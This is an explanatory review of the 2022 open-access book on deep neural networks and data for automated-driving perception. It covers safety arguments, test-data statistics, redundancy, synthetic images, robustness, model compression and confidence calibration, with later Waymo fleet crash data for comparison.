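# "Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving" (2022), edited by Tim Fingscheidt, Hanno Gottschalk and Sebastian Houben

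## What the book is and how it extends the 2021 survey

*Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (2022), edited by Tim Fingscheidt, Hanno Gottschalk and Sebastian Houben, is an open-access Springer volume about the part of an automated car that interprets camera images. It covers how far engineers can make that part safe and how they could show that it is safe. Part I is a survey of the research, revised from an April 2021 preprint. Part II has 14 technical chapters. Fingscheidt and colleagues describe the book through practical questions, such as how much data a network needs for training and testing, and how to tell when its output is uncertain.

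A self-driving car needs a description of its surroundings before it can plan a movement. Its perception system produces this description from sensor data, and for camera images it now relies heavily on deep neural networks (DNNs). A DNN is a many-layered model whose behavior comes from examples instead of programmed rules. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. Two tasks come up throughout the book. Object detection finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each, and semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person.

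### Why established safety methods do not carry over

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, is based on requirements. Verification checks whether a system meets them, and validation checks whether meeting them would be enough for safety. Both need written requirements, but nobody knows how to specify "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is a large part of why engineers train a network on examples.

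Inspecting the finished network does not help much. Engineers can go through ordinary software step by step, but hardly anyone can assess by hand what a single processing step in a DNN contributes to its final behavior, as Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, the preprint behind Part I. The missing specification also hinders mathematical proof, which needs a formal description of the possible inputs and of the property to be proved.

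That leaves testing, but a good test score predicts how a network will perform on the road only if the images there are similar to those in the test, and often they aren't. New weather or a different camera setup can cause a domain shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, which usually lowers performance. Some inputs, called out-of-distribution (OoD), resemble nothing in the training data; Houben and colleagues give carnival and a cycling race as examples. Image classifiers often misclassify such inputs with high confidence. The research institute fortiss says on its project page *KI Absicherung* that a highly automated car has to be safe without a driver who takes over in an emergency.

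### The project and the editors

The German research project KI Absicherung (roughly "safeguarding AI") worked on this problem from July 2019 to June 2022. Its members wanted a stringent safety argument for AI-based perception functions and methods for supplying evidence for it. They worked on one use case, pedestrian detection, which fortiss describes as the example for a whole chain of argument and process. Volkswagen led the consortium, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) was deputy leader and coordinated the scientific work.

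The German Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs contributed 19.2 million euros to a total budget of 41 million. Sources differ on how many organizations took part, but only because they count differently. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* lists 24 partners: four carmakers, five suppliers, seven technology providers and eight research institutes. It lists three external technology partners and a project-management firm separately. Andreas Bär, a participant from Technische Universität Braunschweig, includes these four in the total of 28 on his page *KI Absicherung*. Neither figure includes the subcontractors Bär also mentions, which probably explains why fortiss and Bär's university are missing from the list of 24.

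The book began with a survey that Houben had prepared with many of the project partners. When Fingscheidt saw a first version, he thought it too good to remain a project deliverable and proposed making it the core of a book, with new contributions on specific topics. Fingscheidt holds the chair of signal processing and machine learning in Braunschweig and co-wrote three of the chapters in Part II. Gottschalk, a professor of stochastics in Wuppertal, joined as an editor because of his knowledge of uncertainty and safety. He had spent three years at Siemens Energy working on the probabilistic design of gas turbines, and he co-wrote two chapters. Houben led the project work at Fraunhofer IAIS from early 2020 and is first author of the survey, but he wrote no chapter in Part II.

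Fingscheidt and colleagues say in the preface that several contributions come from outside the project, but they do not mark which ones. Part II is therefore not a consortium report, and its results may not reflect what the project partners agreed on.

### What the survey covers

The survey has 41 authors from 16 institutions, including most of the large German carmakers and suppliers. Houben and colleagues start from "insufficiencies", their term for weaknesses inherent in a learned model, and sort the research by the weakness it addresses. They define a safety mechanism as any method that addresses one or more safety concerns in a feasible way. Safety metrics measure how well it does so.

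They work through five weaknesses and nine groups of methods:

- Networks generalize poorly to data that differ from their training data. The remedies here concern the dataset: detecting outliers, choosing which images to label, and augmentation, which means adding altered or artificial images.
- Small disturbances can ruin an output. Robust training is meant to prevent this, and a separate group of methods deals with adversarial attacks, in which someone manipulates the input on purpose.
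- People cannot follow how a network arrives at an output, hence the research on interpretability.
- Networks overestimate how sure they should be. Under this heading come methods for estimating uncertainty, for combining several networks or sensors, and for verification.
- Large networks are too slow or too big for the computer in a car. Better architectures and model compression address this.

Most mechanisms target only one insufficiency, so the authors conclude that a safety argument for a complex system will usually need several. They also complain repeatedly that researchers had tested robustness and compression methods mostly on image classification, where a network gives a whole picture a single label, and often on small datasets. It was largely unknown whether the same methods work for segmentation and object detection, the tasks that matter in a car.

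### From preprint to Part I

The book keeps most of the preprint's text. The most interesting change is in the abstract. In 2021 Houben and colleagues wrote that systems with DNNs were likely to suffer from "safety concerns", without defining the term. In the book they define safety concerns as properties that rule out deployment because "no argument or experimental setup can help to assess the remaining risk".

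This definition emphasizes the missing estimate of a weakness rather than the weakness itself. If engineers have measured under the relevant conditions that a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, the detector may be far too bad to use, but its error rate is not a safety concern in the new sense. An unknown error rate would be. Taken literally, the definition is too strong, because safety mechanisms are supposed to address safety concerns, and they could not if no argument or experiment could ever help. The sensible reading is that none has helped so far.

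Other changes are smaller. The section on "Verification" became "Verification and Validation", though its stated focus is still verification. A new sentence in the introduction ties interpretability to safety, because engineers might use it to trace a failure to its cause and make a targeted improvement. The preprint credited each section to particular authors, while the book lists all 41 together.

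The conclusion is almost word for word the same in both versions. The authors write that neither the methods they review nor future extensions of them will by themselves provide safe systems, because nobody can fully quantify complex real-world contexts. They ask for practical experience with the methods, evidence from that experience, and a tight safety argument that is then tested in various situations.

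### What Part II adds

The largest addition to Part I is a set of links, one to each of the 14 new chapters, placed under the survey topic that the chapter extends. Of the nine topic groups, only architecture has no link.

| Chapter by | Question | Survey topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic | Do redundant subsystems reduce the test data needed to show better-than-human driving? | Dataset optimization |
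| Stage and colleagues | How can one tell that two image datasets come from different domains? | Domains |
| Hagn and Grau | Do simulated sensor flaws make computer-generated images better training data? | Augmentation |
| Klingner and Fingscheidt | Does learning to estimate depth make a segmentation network more robust? | Robust training |
| Hashemi and colleagues | How can one generate a single disturbance that fools many networks? | Adversarial attacks |
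| Rombach and colleagues | What does a network encode, and what has it learned to ignore? | Intermediate representations |
| Küppers and colleagues | Does a network's stated confidence match how often it is right? | Confidence calibration |
| Riedlinger and colleagues | Do two different kinds of uncertainty measure complement each other? | Uncertainty metrics |
| Chan and colleagues | Can a segmentation network detect unknown objects and learn them as new classes? | Outlier detection |
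| Pavlitskaya and colleagues | Can a combination of specialized networks match one general network? | Ensemble methods |
| Burton and colleagues | What evidence and acceptance criteria does a safety argument need? | Verification and validation |
| Grau and colleagues | Can generated traffic scenes serve to validate a perception network? | Verification and validation |
| Gannamaneni and colleagues | Is the share of a network's neurons that tests activate a useful measure of quality? | Robust training |
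| Varghese and colleagues | Can one shrink a network and make it more robust at the same time? | Model compression |

At least nine of the chapters deal with segmentation or object detection, so Part II partly addresses the survey's criticism about image classification.

How far the book extends the 2021 survey depends on the topic. In 2021 the authors called uncertainty-based and generative methods for out-of-distribution (OoD) detection promising, but left open whether they would work for segmentation and object detection. For segmentation, Chan and colleagues now offer a method that flags unknown objects where the network's output is most uncertain. For object detection, the closest work in Part II is by Riedlinger and colleagues on uncertainty, a related but different problem. Fingscheidt and colleagues left the old sentence about the open question in Part I, directly after the new link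 to Chan's chapter, and it still seems accurate, at least for object detection.

Part II also takes up the warning that methods alone will not make a system safe. Burton and colleagues construct an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Most of the other chapters instead supply methods or measurements that such an argument could use.

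Three of those chapters show how varied the material is. In one, Stage and colleagues try to detect a domain shift between two datasets without labels or a finished perception network. They train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. They then measure how much the lists for new images differ from those for training images, or how badly the network rebuilds the new images. They tested 24 combinations of network and measure on five shifts: from sun to snow, rain and night in Oxford; from the small town of Gaimersheim to Munich; and from Boston to Singapore.

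Three of the 24 combinations detected all five shifts, one of them only barely. About a third of the combinations detected the Munich shift and nearly all detected the Singapore shift. If success on each shift were independent of the others, two or three combinations would detect all five by luck. The method may well be useful for choosing data, but the choice of the best combination needs to be tested on further datasets.

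Rombach and colleagues study what a trained network ignores. They use invertible networks, which can be run backwards without losing information, to generate many different images that share the same internal representation in the network under study. The network encodes what these images have in common and has learned to ignore what varies among them. A second invertible network translates the result into concepts that people understand, such as hair color. Applied to the face-recognition network FaceNet, the method showed that glasses count as part of a person's identity at every layer examined, so the network may fail to recognize people who have just put theirs on. The experiments use faces, animals, digits and general photographs but no driving data, and the method's value for a pedestrian detector remains to be shown.

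The survey suggested using one network for city streets and another for highways, with an OoD detector to switch between them. Pavlitskaya and colleagues take a similar approach in their chapter, using a mixture of experts. It combines two specialized segmentation networks with a small third one, the gate, which decides for each image how much weight each expert gets. The combination matched a single general network, beat it on some subsets of the data, and did better than merging the experts' outputs by a fixed rule. Engineers can also look for pixels that the combined system assigns to a class neither expert chose. Those image regions are probably difficult, and the training data may need more examples like them. However, Pavlitskaya and colleagues compared design variants on the test data, and they caution that the comparison must be repeated on separate validation data to be sure that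 the choices generalize.

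## Whether redundancy or synthetic images can reduce the need for real test data

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, the preprint of their chapter, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) worked out how much testing a direct statistical proof of a perception network's safety would require. They took their safety target from an ethics commission at the German transport ministry, which wrote in 2017 that approval of automated systems is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human drivers cause, "in the sense of a positive risk balance".

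### How many images a direct test needs

German roads had 3,046 deaths in 2019, or 4.0 per billion kilometers driven. That is one death per 250 million km.

Suppose an automated car causes a death on any given kilometer with probability p. It then drives N kilometers without a death with probability (1 − p)^N, which for small p is close to e^(−pN). A tester who sees no deaths can conclude that the true rate is below p if such a clean run would have been very unlikely otherwise, say with a probability of at most α. Solving for N gives

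N = −ln(α) / p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so a car has to drive about 750 million km without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If one person dies during the test, it needs about 1.2 billion km.

Gottschalk and colleagues want more than parity, and they want to test the camera perception on labeled images, so they add several factors.

| Factor | Best case | Worst case | Where it comes from |
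| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance per death caused by a human driver | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Official statistics; the tenfold higher value is ad hoc |
| Distance between labeled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Ad hoc |
| Statistical factor −ln(α) | 3 (95% confidence) | 9.2 (99.99%) | Derived, for a chosen confidence |
| How much safer than a human | 10 times | 100 times | Ad hoc |
| Share of the acceptable risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 | Ad hoc |
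| Labeled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | Product of the above |

The authors call these choices ad hoc but give reasons for most of them. Frames a few centimeters apart are nearly identical, so labeling all of them would add little. If cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, about 30 people a year would still die on Germany's roads, compared with about four killed by lightning. The authors do not discount frames that look harmless, because some fatal crashes with driver-assistance systems began in situations that people would have considered harmless.

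Still, the worst case is about 15,000 times the best case, and the ad hoc choices account for a factor of 5,000 in that difference. Without the requirements for extra safety and for a perception share, the best case falls to 75 billion frames. That is a huge number, but it may still be feasible for a whole industry.

Labeling is the expensive part. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labeling 1.5 trillion frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's GDP in 2019. (For the worst case, the chapter gives 51,800 trillion euros in the text and ten times as much in its table; the table is right.) The chapter suggests that a strong network could supply provisional labels, and that humans could label a moderate subset to measure how reliable those labels are.

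They conclude that it is largely infeasible to prove directly that automated cars drive better than people. They add that this has no bearing on whether the cars would in fact do so, which they expect in the long run.

### What redundancy would save

Redundancy means using several subsystems for the same task, so that one can succeed where another fails. If two networks detect pedestrians and either can trigger a reaction, the car misses a pedestrian only when both networks do. If each fails with probability p and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p².

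In the best case above, the perception system is allowed one fatal failure per 5 billion km. Two independent networks together meet that target if each fails no more than once in about 71,000 km, a rate that testers can check. They would need 52.2 million labeled frames. That figure includes a separate test set for each network and corrects for the greater chance of a good result by luck when running two tests.

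The exact number depends on what counts as a trial. Gottschalk and colleagues treat each kilometer as one trial, but if each 10-meter frame is a trial, their formula gives 5.2 million.

The trouble starts when failures are not independent. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A variable of this kind with mean p has variance p(1 − p). The error correlation ρ, which runs from −1 to 1, is the covariance of the two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, so the covariance is ρp(1 − p). The probability that both networks fail is the mean of the product of the two variables, which equals the product of their means plus the covariance:

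p_system = p² + ρp(1 − p)

For a good network, p² is much smaller than p, so the term containing ρ dominates even when ρ is small. With one failure in 71,000 km and a correlation of 0.01, this second term is about 700 times the first. To compensate, each network's failure rate has to be about 700 times lower, and showing that takes about 700 times as much data.

| Best case, labeled frames | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.01 |
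| --- | --- | --- |
| Two subsystems | 52.2 million | 36.9 billion |
| Three subsystems | 2.1 million | 6.15 billion |

The bottom row differs from the published chapter, which contains two slips that don't affect its argument. Gottschalk and colleagues give 1.54 million frames for three independent subsystems, without the correction for multiple tests that they apply to two subsystems and to the worst case for three. For three correlated subsystems they give 5.04 billion frames, apparently because they swapped the corrections for the best and worst cases.

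A carmaker could in principle measure the correlation and show that it is low enough, but that takes about as much data as the direct test. Redundancy gives its full benefit only if ρ is no larger than p. The statistical error of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so estimating ρ to within p takes a few multiples of 1/p² observations. A direct test needs a similar number, because the whole system has to meet a failure rate of p². A low correlation shows up only in how rarely both networks fail together, and these joint failures are too rare to count.

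So confidence in independence has to come from somewhere else, for instance from knowing that two sensors work on different physical principles.

### How correlated the errors of real networks are

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of simple networks on two small image-classification tasks, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (tiny photos of animals and vehicles), and measured how correlated the errors in each pair were. They varied whether the two networks shared their training data, architecture and method for setting initial weights.

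With the same training data, the correlation was 0.71 on EMNIST and 0.73 to 0.74 on CIFAR10. With separate training data, it fell to 0.57 or 0.58 on EMNIST and 0.65 or 0.66 on CIFAR10. Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. These results make it less likely that two teams could get independent networks by working separately.

At a correlation of 0.57, testing the redundant networks separately takes more frames than testing the whole system. Each network is allowed to fail only 1.75 times as often as the whole system, while the separate test sets and the correction multiply the data needed by 2.46. Redundancy reduces the test data only when the correlation is below about 0.4.

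The correlation between the two networks' errors also varied with how uncertain the networks were. It dropped to about 0.25 among the most uncertain eighth of the images. Among the images on which the networks were most confident, it was close to 1, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. This is the most worrying pattern for a car, although wrong or ambiguous labels may explain part of it.

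They then tried to train the networks to be independent by penalizing them whenever one erred and the other favored the same wrong answer. On EMNIST, a mild penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's pooled accuracy by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but largely by making the networks less accurate. Their average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%, and when five networks were trained this way, one fell to 39%.

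Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better. In an experiment with three-dimensional handwritten digits, each of five networks received a flat image from a different angle. Without special training, the mean correlation was about 0.25. The task was harder, though, and single networks got only 70 to 82% right. At least one of the five was right 97% of the time, compared with nearly 100% if they had been independent. A car that reacts whenever any one of five networks raises an alarm would also brake for many objects that aren't there.

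These are toy experiments, presented as preliminary. We cannot infer from five views of a digit how correlated the errors are between a real camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The networks also erred on roughly a tenth to a third of the images, while the calculation concerns failures that occur once in tens of thousands of kilometers. The correlation could be quite different for such rare failures. The experiments do show that the independence of errors has to be justified rather than assumed.

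### What driverless fleets can now show

Gottschalk and colleagues warned that putting cars on the road without first assessing the risk would mean judging it afterwards, from experience with a large fleet. Such experience now exists in the United States.

The robotaxi operator Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was 127 million miles at the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025) and 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities.

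| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent. Many crashes involving human drivers are never reported to police, and Waymo corrects for this only in the injury row, so the other two rows may understate its advantage.

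These figures come from Waymo itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer than for human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Streetsblog USA (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), though Streetsblog USA notes that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable could explain the difference.

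Injuries and airbag deployments allow a direct comparison with human driving, and so do serious injuries and deaths taken together. Deaths alone do not yet allow one, because Waymo's main comparison does not separate them from serious injuries, and the combined category has about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark.

The rule for N explains the difference. Germany had 509 injuries for every four deaths, so showing parity with human drivers on injuries takes only about 6 million km, and Waymo has driven more than 70 times that. Showing parity on deaths takes 750 million km. Waymo added about 82 million km in the second quarter of 2026 and at that pace would reach 750 million around the middle of 2027, but the clean-run rule would apply only if nobody had died by then. The German figure is only a rough benchmark, because it covers all kinds of roads, while Waymo's comparison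 leaves out freeways. Showing that a car is ten times safer than human drivers, the lowest goal in the chapter, would take 7.5 billion km.

Fleet data avoid the labeling problem, because crashes can be counted without anyone drawing boxes on images. They do not replace testing before deployment, because a carmaker needs evidence about a new perception system before the first trip. Fleet data also reflect the performance of a whole car with all its sensors, so an engineer cannot use them to judge the camera network alone. The cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, as Quartz (2026) points out. There is also little data on other companies' cars, since Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

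### Making synthetic images look like camera images

Synthetic, or computer-generated, images could be a source of test data. The rendering software tracks which object each pixel belongs to, so it can label the images automatically, and engineers can stage dangerous situations without endangering anyone. The drawback is the domain shift, or difference, between rendered and real images.

Hagn and Grau addressed one cause of the gap between synthetic and real images: rendered images lack the noise, blur and colored fringes that real cameras add. They apply such flaws to the synthetic images of KI Absicherung in a fixed order, starting with blur and color fringes, then random noise, then an automatic exposure that saturates the brightest 2% of pixels, and finally a brightness curve like a real camera's. They measured the settings by hand on a few images from Cityscapes, a collection of street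 scenes from German cities.

To see whether this helped, Hagn and Grau trained one segmentation network on synthetic images and another on Cityscapes, and tested both on the same 500 real Cityscapes images. They scored each image by mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. They then compared the two networks' distributions of scores using the earth mover's distance, which here is the average gap between the scores once both lists are sorted. A distance of 0 would mean that training on synthetic images works as well as training on real ones.

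An optimizer then adjusted the camera settings to shrink this distance.

| Training images | mIoU on Cityscapes | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic, clean | 40.4% | 32.67 |
| Synthetic, measured camera flaws | 44.7% | 29.84 |
| Synthetic, optimized camera flaws | 47.6% | 26.48 |
| Cityscapes | 81.6% | – |

(The chapter's abstract gives the best distance as 27.48, but the text and the results table have 26.48.)

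The camera flaws probably do help, but the optimizer's changes in the last step can hardly account for three points of mIoU. It raised the share of saturated pixels only from 2.0 to 2.11% and changed the noise level in the seventh decimal place. Chance differences between training runs seem a more likely cause, and Hagn and Grau report only one result per setting. They did show that six networks trained on Cityscapes from different starting weights scored almost identically on Cityscapes, but we can't infer from this how much networks trained on synthetic images vary when tested on real ones.

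Even if its results are taken at face value, the method closes less than a fifth of the gap to training on real images overall. The score for people rose from 51% to 60%, compared with 83% with real images. The score for traffic signs stayed at about 14%, compared with 70%.

In their comparison with other datasets, networks trained on other real datasets had distances to Cityscapes of only 4 to 13. A network trained on Synscapes, a different synthetic dataset, reached 20.62, clearly better than the optimized images. So scene content and rendering quality probably account for more of the gap than the camera flaws do.

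### Generating scenes to find failures

Grau, Hagn and Syed Sha use synthetic images for testing instead of training. Their scene generator places buildings, cars and people according to probabilistic rules, choosing from about 500 models, 180 of them people. A second module varies details such as where a person stands or the time of day. The camera simulation from Hagn and Grau's chapter then adds camera flaws.

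The rules spread people across the scene roughly as in Cityscapes. In an earlier synthetic dataset from the project, nearly all the people stood in a narrow band on the sidewalk. A network trained on that dataset labeled the ground under a pedestrian as sidewalk even when the person stood in the road, presumably because the training images rarely showed anyone there.

One experiment used about 30,000 rendered images, each showing one person hidden to varying degrees behind other objects. Of two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, one stayed reliable until about 35% of the person was hidden, while the other got worse from about 15%. Results varied widely at every level of occlusion, so other factors matter too.

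In another test, researchers ran a pedestrian detector on 2,640 images and looked only at people who were close and at most a quarter hidden, which should be easy cases. The detector missed six of the person models at least some of the time. It never found a physician in white clothes, and it often missed a woman and a man in traditional Arab dress. The researchers suspect that the training data had no such people and that adding them would fix the problem, but they did not try it.

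Synthetic images look most useful for this kind of search, because the results help engineers decide what data to collect next. They are much less suited to supplying the huge numbers of frames in Gottschalk's calculation. Grau and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes to render one frame, so even 52.2 million frames would take a single machine about 1,000 years. Faster rendering would shorten that time but would not reduce the domain shift.

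Hagn and Grau write that testing on synthetic images is valid only if one can verify that the weaknesses it reveals do not come from the difference between synthetic and real images. Nobody has verified this for the missed pedestrians. Both the training and test images were synthetic, so the obvious next experiment is to photograph people in white coats and traditional dress on real streets and see whether a detector trained on real images also misses them.

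## Making networks withstand disturbed images and report their own uncertainty

When engineers find a weakness in a network, they can try to remove it through training. If that fails, a warning that the output might be wrong could still let the car slow down or rely on another sensor. Six chapters of the book cover these two approaches.

### Learning depth to withstand noise

Klingner and Fingscheidt (2022) train a segmentation network to also estimate depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. Both tasks share an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into internal features. Sharing it is meant to make the features harder to disturb, because they have to serve both tasks. After training, engineers can drop the depth part, so the network needs no extra computing time in the car.

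The network can learn to estimate depth from any ordinary driving video, so nobody has to label distances by hand, which would be impractical. It estimates the depth of each pixel in one frame, and a second network estimates how the camera moved between that frame and a neighboring one. Software uses both estimates to redraw the neighboring frame as it would look from the first frame's camera position. If the depth is wrong, the redrawn image doesn't match the real first frame, and training reduces this mismatch.

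Klingner and Fingscheidt trained segmentation on the 2,975 labeled Cityscapes images. For depth they used either 83,300 unlabeled Cityscapes frames or 28,937 frames from KITTI, another collection of German street scenes. They disturbed the images with random noise or with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. Strength is the typical change in a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows what share of its mIoU on clean images each network kept, and the ranges cover four settings of the method that balances the two tasks.

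| Disturbance and strength | Segmentation only | With depth from Cityscapes | With depth from KITTI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, 8 | 44.7% | 41.8–45.4% | 60.7–65.4% |
| Noise, 16 | 18.4% | 8.0–15.6% | 27.5–33.3% |
| Attack, 1 | 51.0% | 61.0–61.5% | 57.8–62.3% |
| Attack, 8 | 9.6% | 16.2–21.8% | 30.4–33.4% |

Training on depth with Cityscapes helped against attacks but not against strong noise, while using KITTI helped against both with about a third as many frames. The depth task makes it possible to use unlabeled video, but Klingner and Fingscheidt conclude that the gain comes mainly from the additional data from another domain rather than from the task itself.

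Results on clean images also improved, from 63.5% mIoU to between 65.7% and 67.9% on Cityscapes. This depends on balancing the tasks automatically. With one badly chosen manual weighting, the score on KITTI fell from 43.0% to 29.8%.

All of these figures are averages over a set of images. A network that keeps 65% of its score may miss a pedestrian completely in one image and be unaffected in the next. Guaranteeing the output for a single image would require a proof that no disturbance up to a certain size can change it, and none of the six chapters offers one. Hashemi and colleagues show that attackers don't need to tailor the disturbance to each image, because one fixed pattern can mislead several different networks on most images. They propose using such patterns to test robustness.

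### Compressing a network without losing robustness

Networks in cars have to be small as well as robust, and Varghese and colleagues try to achieve both. They distort training images with random mixtures of blur, color changes and spatter, and penalize the network if its outputs for the clean and distorted versions differ. During the same training, they set the network's smallest weights to zero (pruning) and round the rest to 8-bit numbers.

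With 30% of the weights pruned, a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network shrank from 237 to 52 megabytes. Its average mIoU on distorted Cityscapes images rose from 44.0 to 52.5%, while its score on clean images fell from 69.8 to 68.1%. The same robust training without compression gave 53.7% on distorted images, so compression cost only about one point. The test distortions were kinds of noise and blur that the training had not included. (The abstract gives gains of 8.39 points on Cityscapes and 2.93 on the project's synthetic images, but the results tables show 8.47 and 9.37 at this level of pruning.)

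Doing the two steps one after the other worked much worse than combining them. Robust training followed by compression scored 37.1% on distorted images, below the original network. The network saw no distorted images while it was retrained after pruning, so it probably lost what it had learned. The reverse order scored 43.4%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the joint method trains with the rounding errors, while the other two round only at the end. In a separate test, rounding only at the end lowered the score by 2.8 points.

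Rounding also cut the computing time on a server processor from 5.2 to 2.7 seconds, which is still far too slow for driving. The chapter includes no timings for the hardware in a car.

### What large pretrained models have changed

Klingner and Fingscheidt used ResNet18, a small network by current standards. Most older methods for coping with unfamiliar surroundings relied on networks of this kind, according to *Multi-Granularity Feature Calibration via VFM for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025). Researchers have since turned to vision foundation models, large networks already trained on huge and varied image collections, which they adapt to their own tasks. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Schwonberg and Gottschalk compare the published methods and find that foundation models significantly influence how well segmentation works in unseen domains.

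This fits the result with the KITTI videos, where variety in the images mattered more than the extra task. Conditions described as "unseen" are also less likely to be new to a model than they were in 2022, because the many pictures used in pretraining probably include snow and foreign streets.

*Stronger, Steadier & Superior* (2025) still uses depth, adding it from a pretrained model on the grounds that methods using only color images remain susceptible to changes in lighting and texture. These comparisons test how foundation models cope with new surroundings, not with deliberate attacks. Foundation models are also usually much larger than DeepLabv3+, so compression is more pressing, and Varghese's joint method would need to be tested again at that size.

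### When 90% confidence should mean 90%

An object detector attaches a confidence to every bounding box. Calibration is the match between this confidence and how often the detector is right. If a detector makes 100 detections with 90% confidence and 75 are correct, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

To get one figure for all detections, Küppers and colleagues sort them into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin, and average the gaps. The result is the detection expected calibration error:

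D-ECE = Σ (N_m / N) · |precision_m − confidence_m|

Here N_m is the number of detections in bin m, N is the total, and precision is the share of detections that are correct. If the detector in the example also makes 300 detections with 60% confidence and 180 are correct, the gap in that bin is zero and the error is 100/400 × 15 = 3.75 points. (The chapter prints the weight as 1/N_m, evidently a slip. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) has the formula with the correct weight.)

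An average like this can hide errors that depend on where an object is in the image. Suppose 45 of the 50 detections near the center are correct, but only 30 of the 50 near the edges are. A correction based on confidence alone lowers the confidence of all 100 detections to 75%. The calibration error drops to zero, but the confidence is now 15 points too low in the center, where it was right before, and still 15 points too high at the edges.

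Küppers and colleagues found that a pedestrian detector's error grew toward the image edges. Objects there are often cut off, and small objects consist of few pixels, so a detector is probably wrong about both more often without its confidence falling to match. The researchers therefore include the position and size of the box when correcting the confidence. In one street scene, the detector gave two riders 99% confidence each. The standard correction lowered these values to 88% and 87%, and the position-dependent one to 95% and 85%.

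Both corrections are post-hoc, meaning engineers fit them after training, using labeled images held back for this purpose, and leave the network unchanged. Küppers and colleagues tested them on Cityscapes and on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A detection counted as correct if it had the right class and its box had an IoU of at least 0.5 (0.75 in a stricter test) with the true box. The table gives results for logistic calibration, which fits an S-shaped curve. It includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better.

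| Detector and dataset | D-ECE before | D-ECE after standard correction | Brier before | Brier, standard | Brier, position-dependent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.8% | 4.4% | 0.206 | 0.158 | 0.175 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 10.1% | 4.5% | 0.171 | 0.161 | 0.177 |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 10.8% | 3.3% | 0.146 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes, stricter overlap | 29.5% | 4.4% | 0.271 | 0.136 | 0.140 |

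The standard correction clearly works. The case for the position-dependent one is weaker than the chapter suggests, because its Brier score is worse than the standard correction's in every test of object detection, and for RetinaNet in the table it is worse than with no correction. The likely reason is that it has more parameters, fitted separately for each class, and too little data to fit them. The position-dependent correction did reduce a version of D-ECE that also sorts detections by position and size, but that version leaves out bins with fewer than eight detections, probably many of the 3,125 possible bins per class.

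For semantic segmentation, Küppers and colleagues measured calibration errors below half a percentage point and concluded that these networks need no correction. That seems too optimistic, because they also note that most values lie at low confidence, where there is little room for error. One of their networks on COCO had a D-ECE of only 0.455%, but its log loss, which weights confident mistakes heavily, was 5.8. This is worse than the 5.1 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over all 171 classes.

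### Calibration since the book

Later researchers have mostly confirmed the post-hoc approach but criticized the measure. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) sums up the objections of Kuzucu and colleagues, who point out that D-ECE depends on the confidence threshold and neglects missed objects. A detector that reports only a few very safe detections can therefore reach an error near zero while overlooking everything else, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) also shows. This is a serious defect when detecting pedestrians. The 2024 paper proposes a measure that works object by object and so includes the missed ones.

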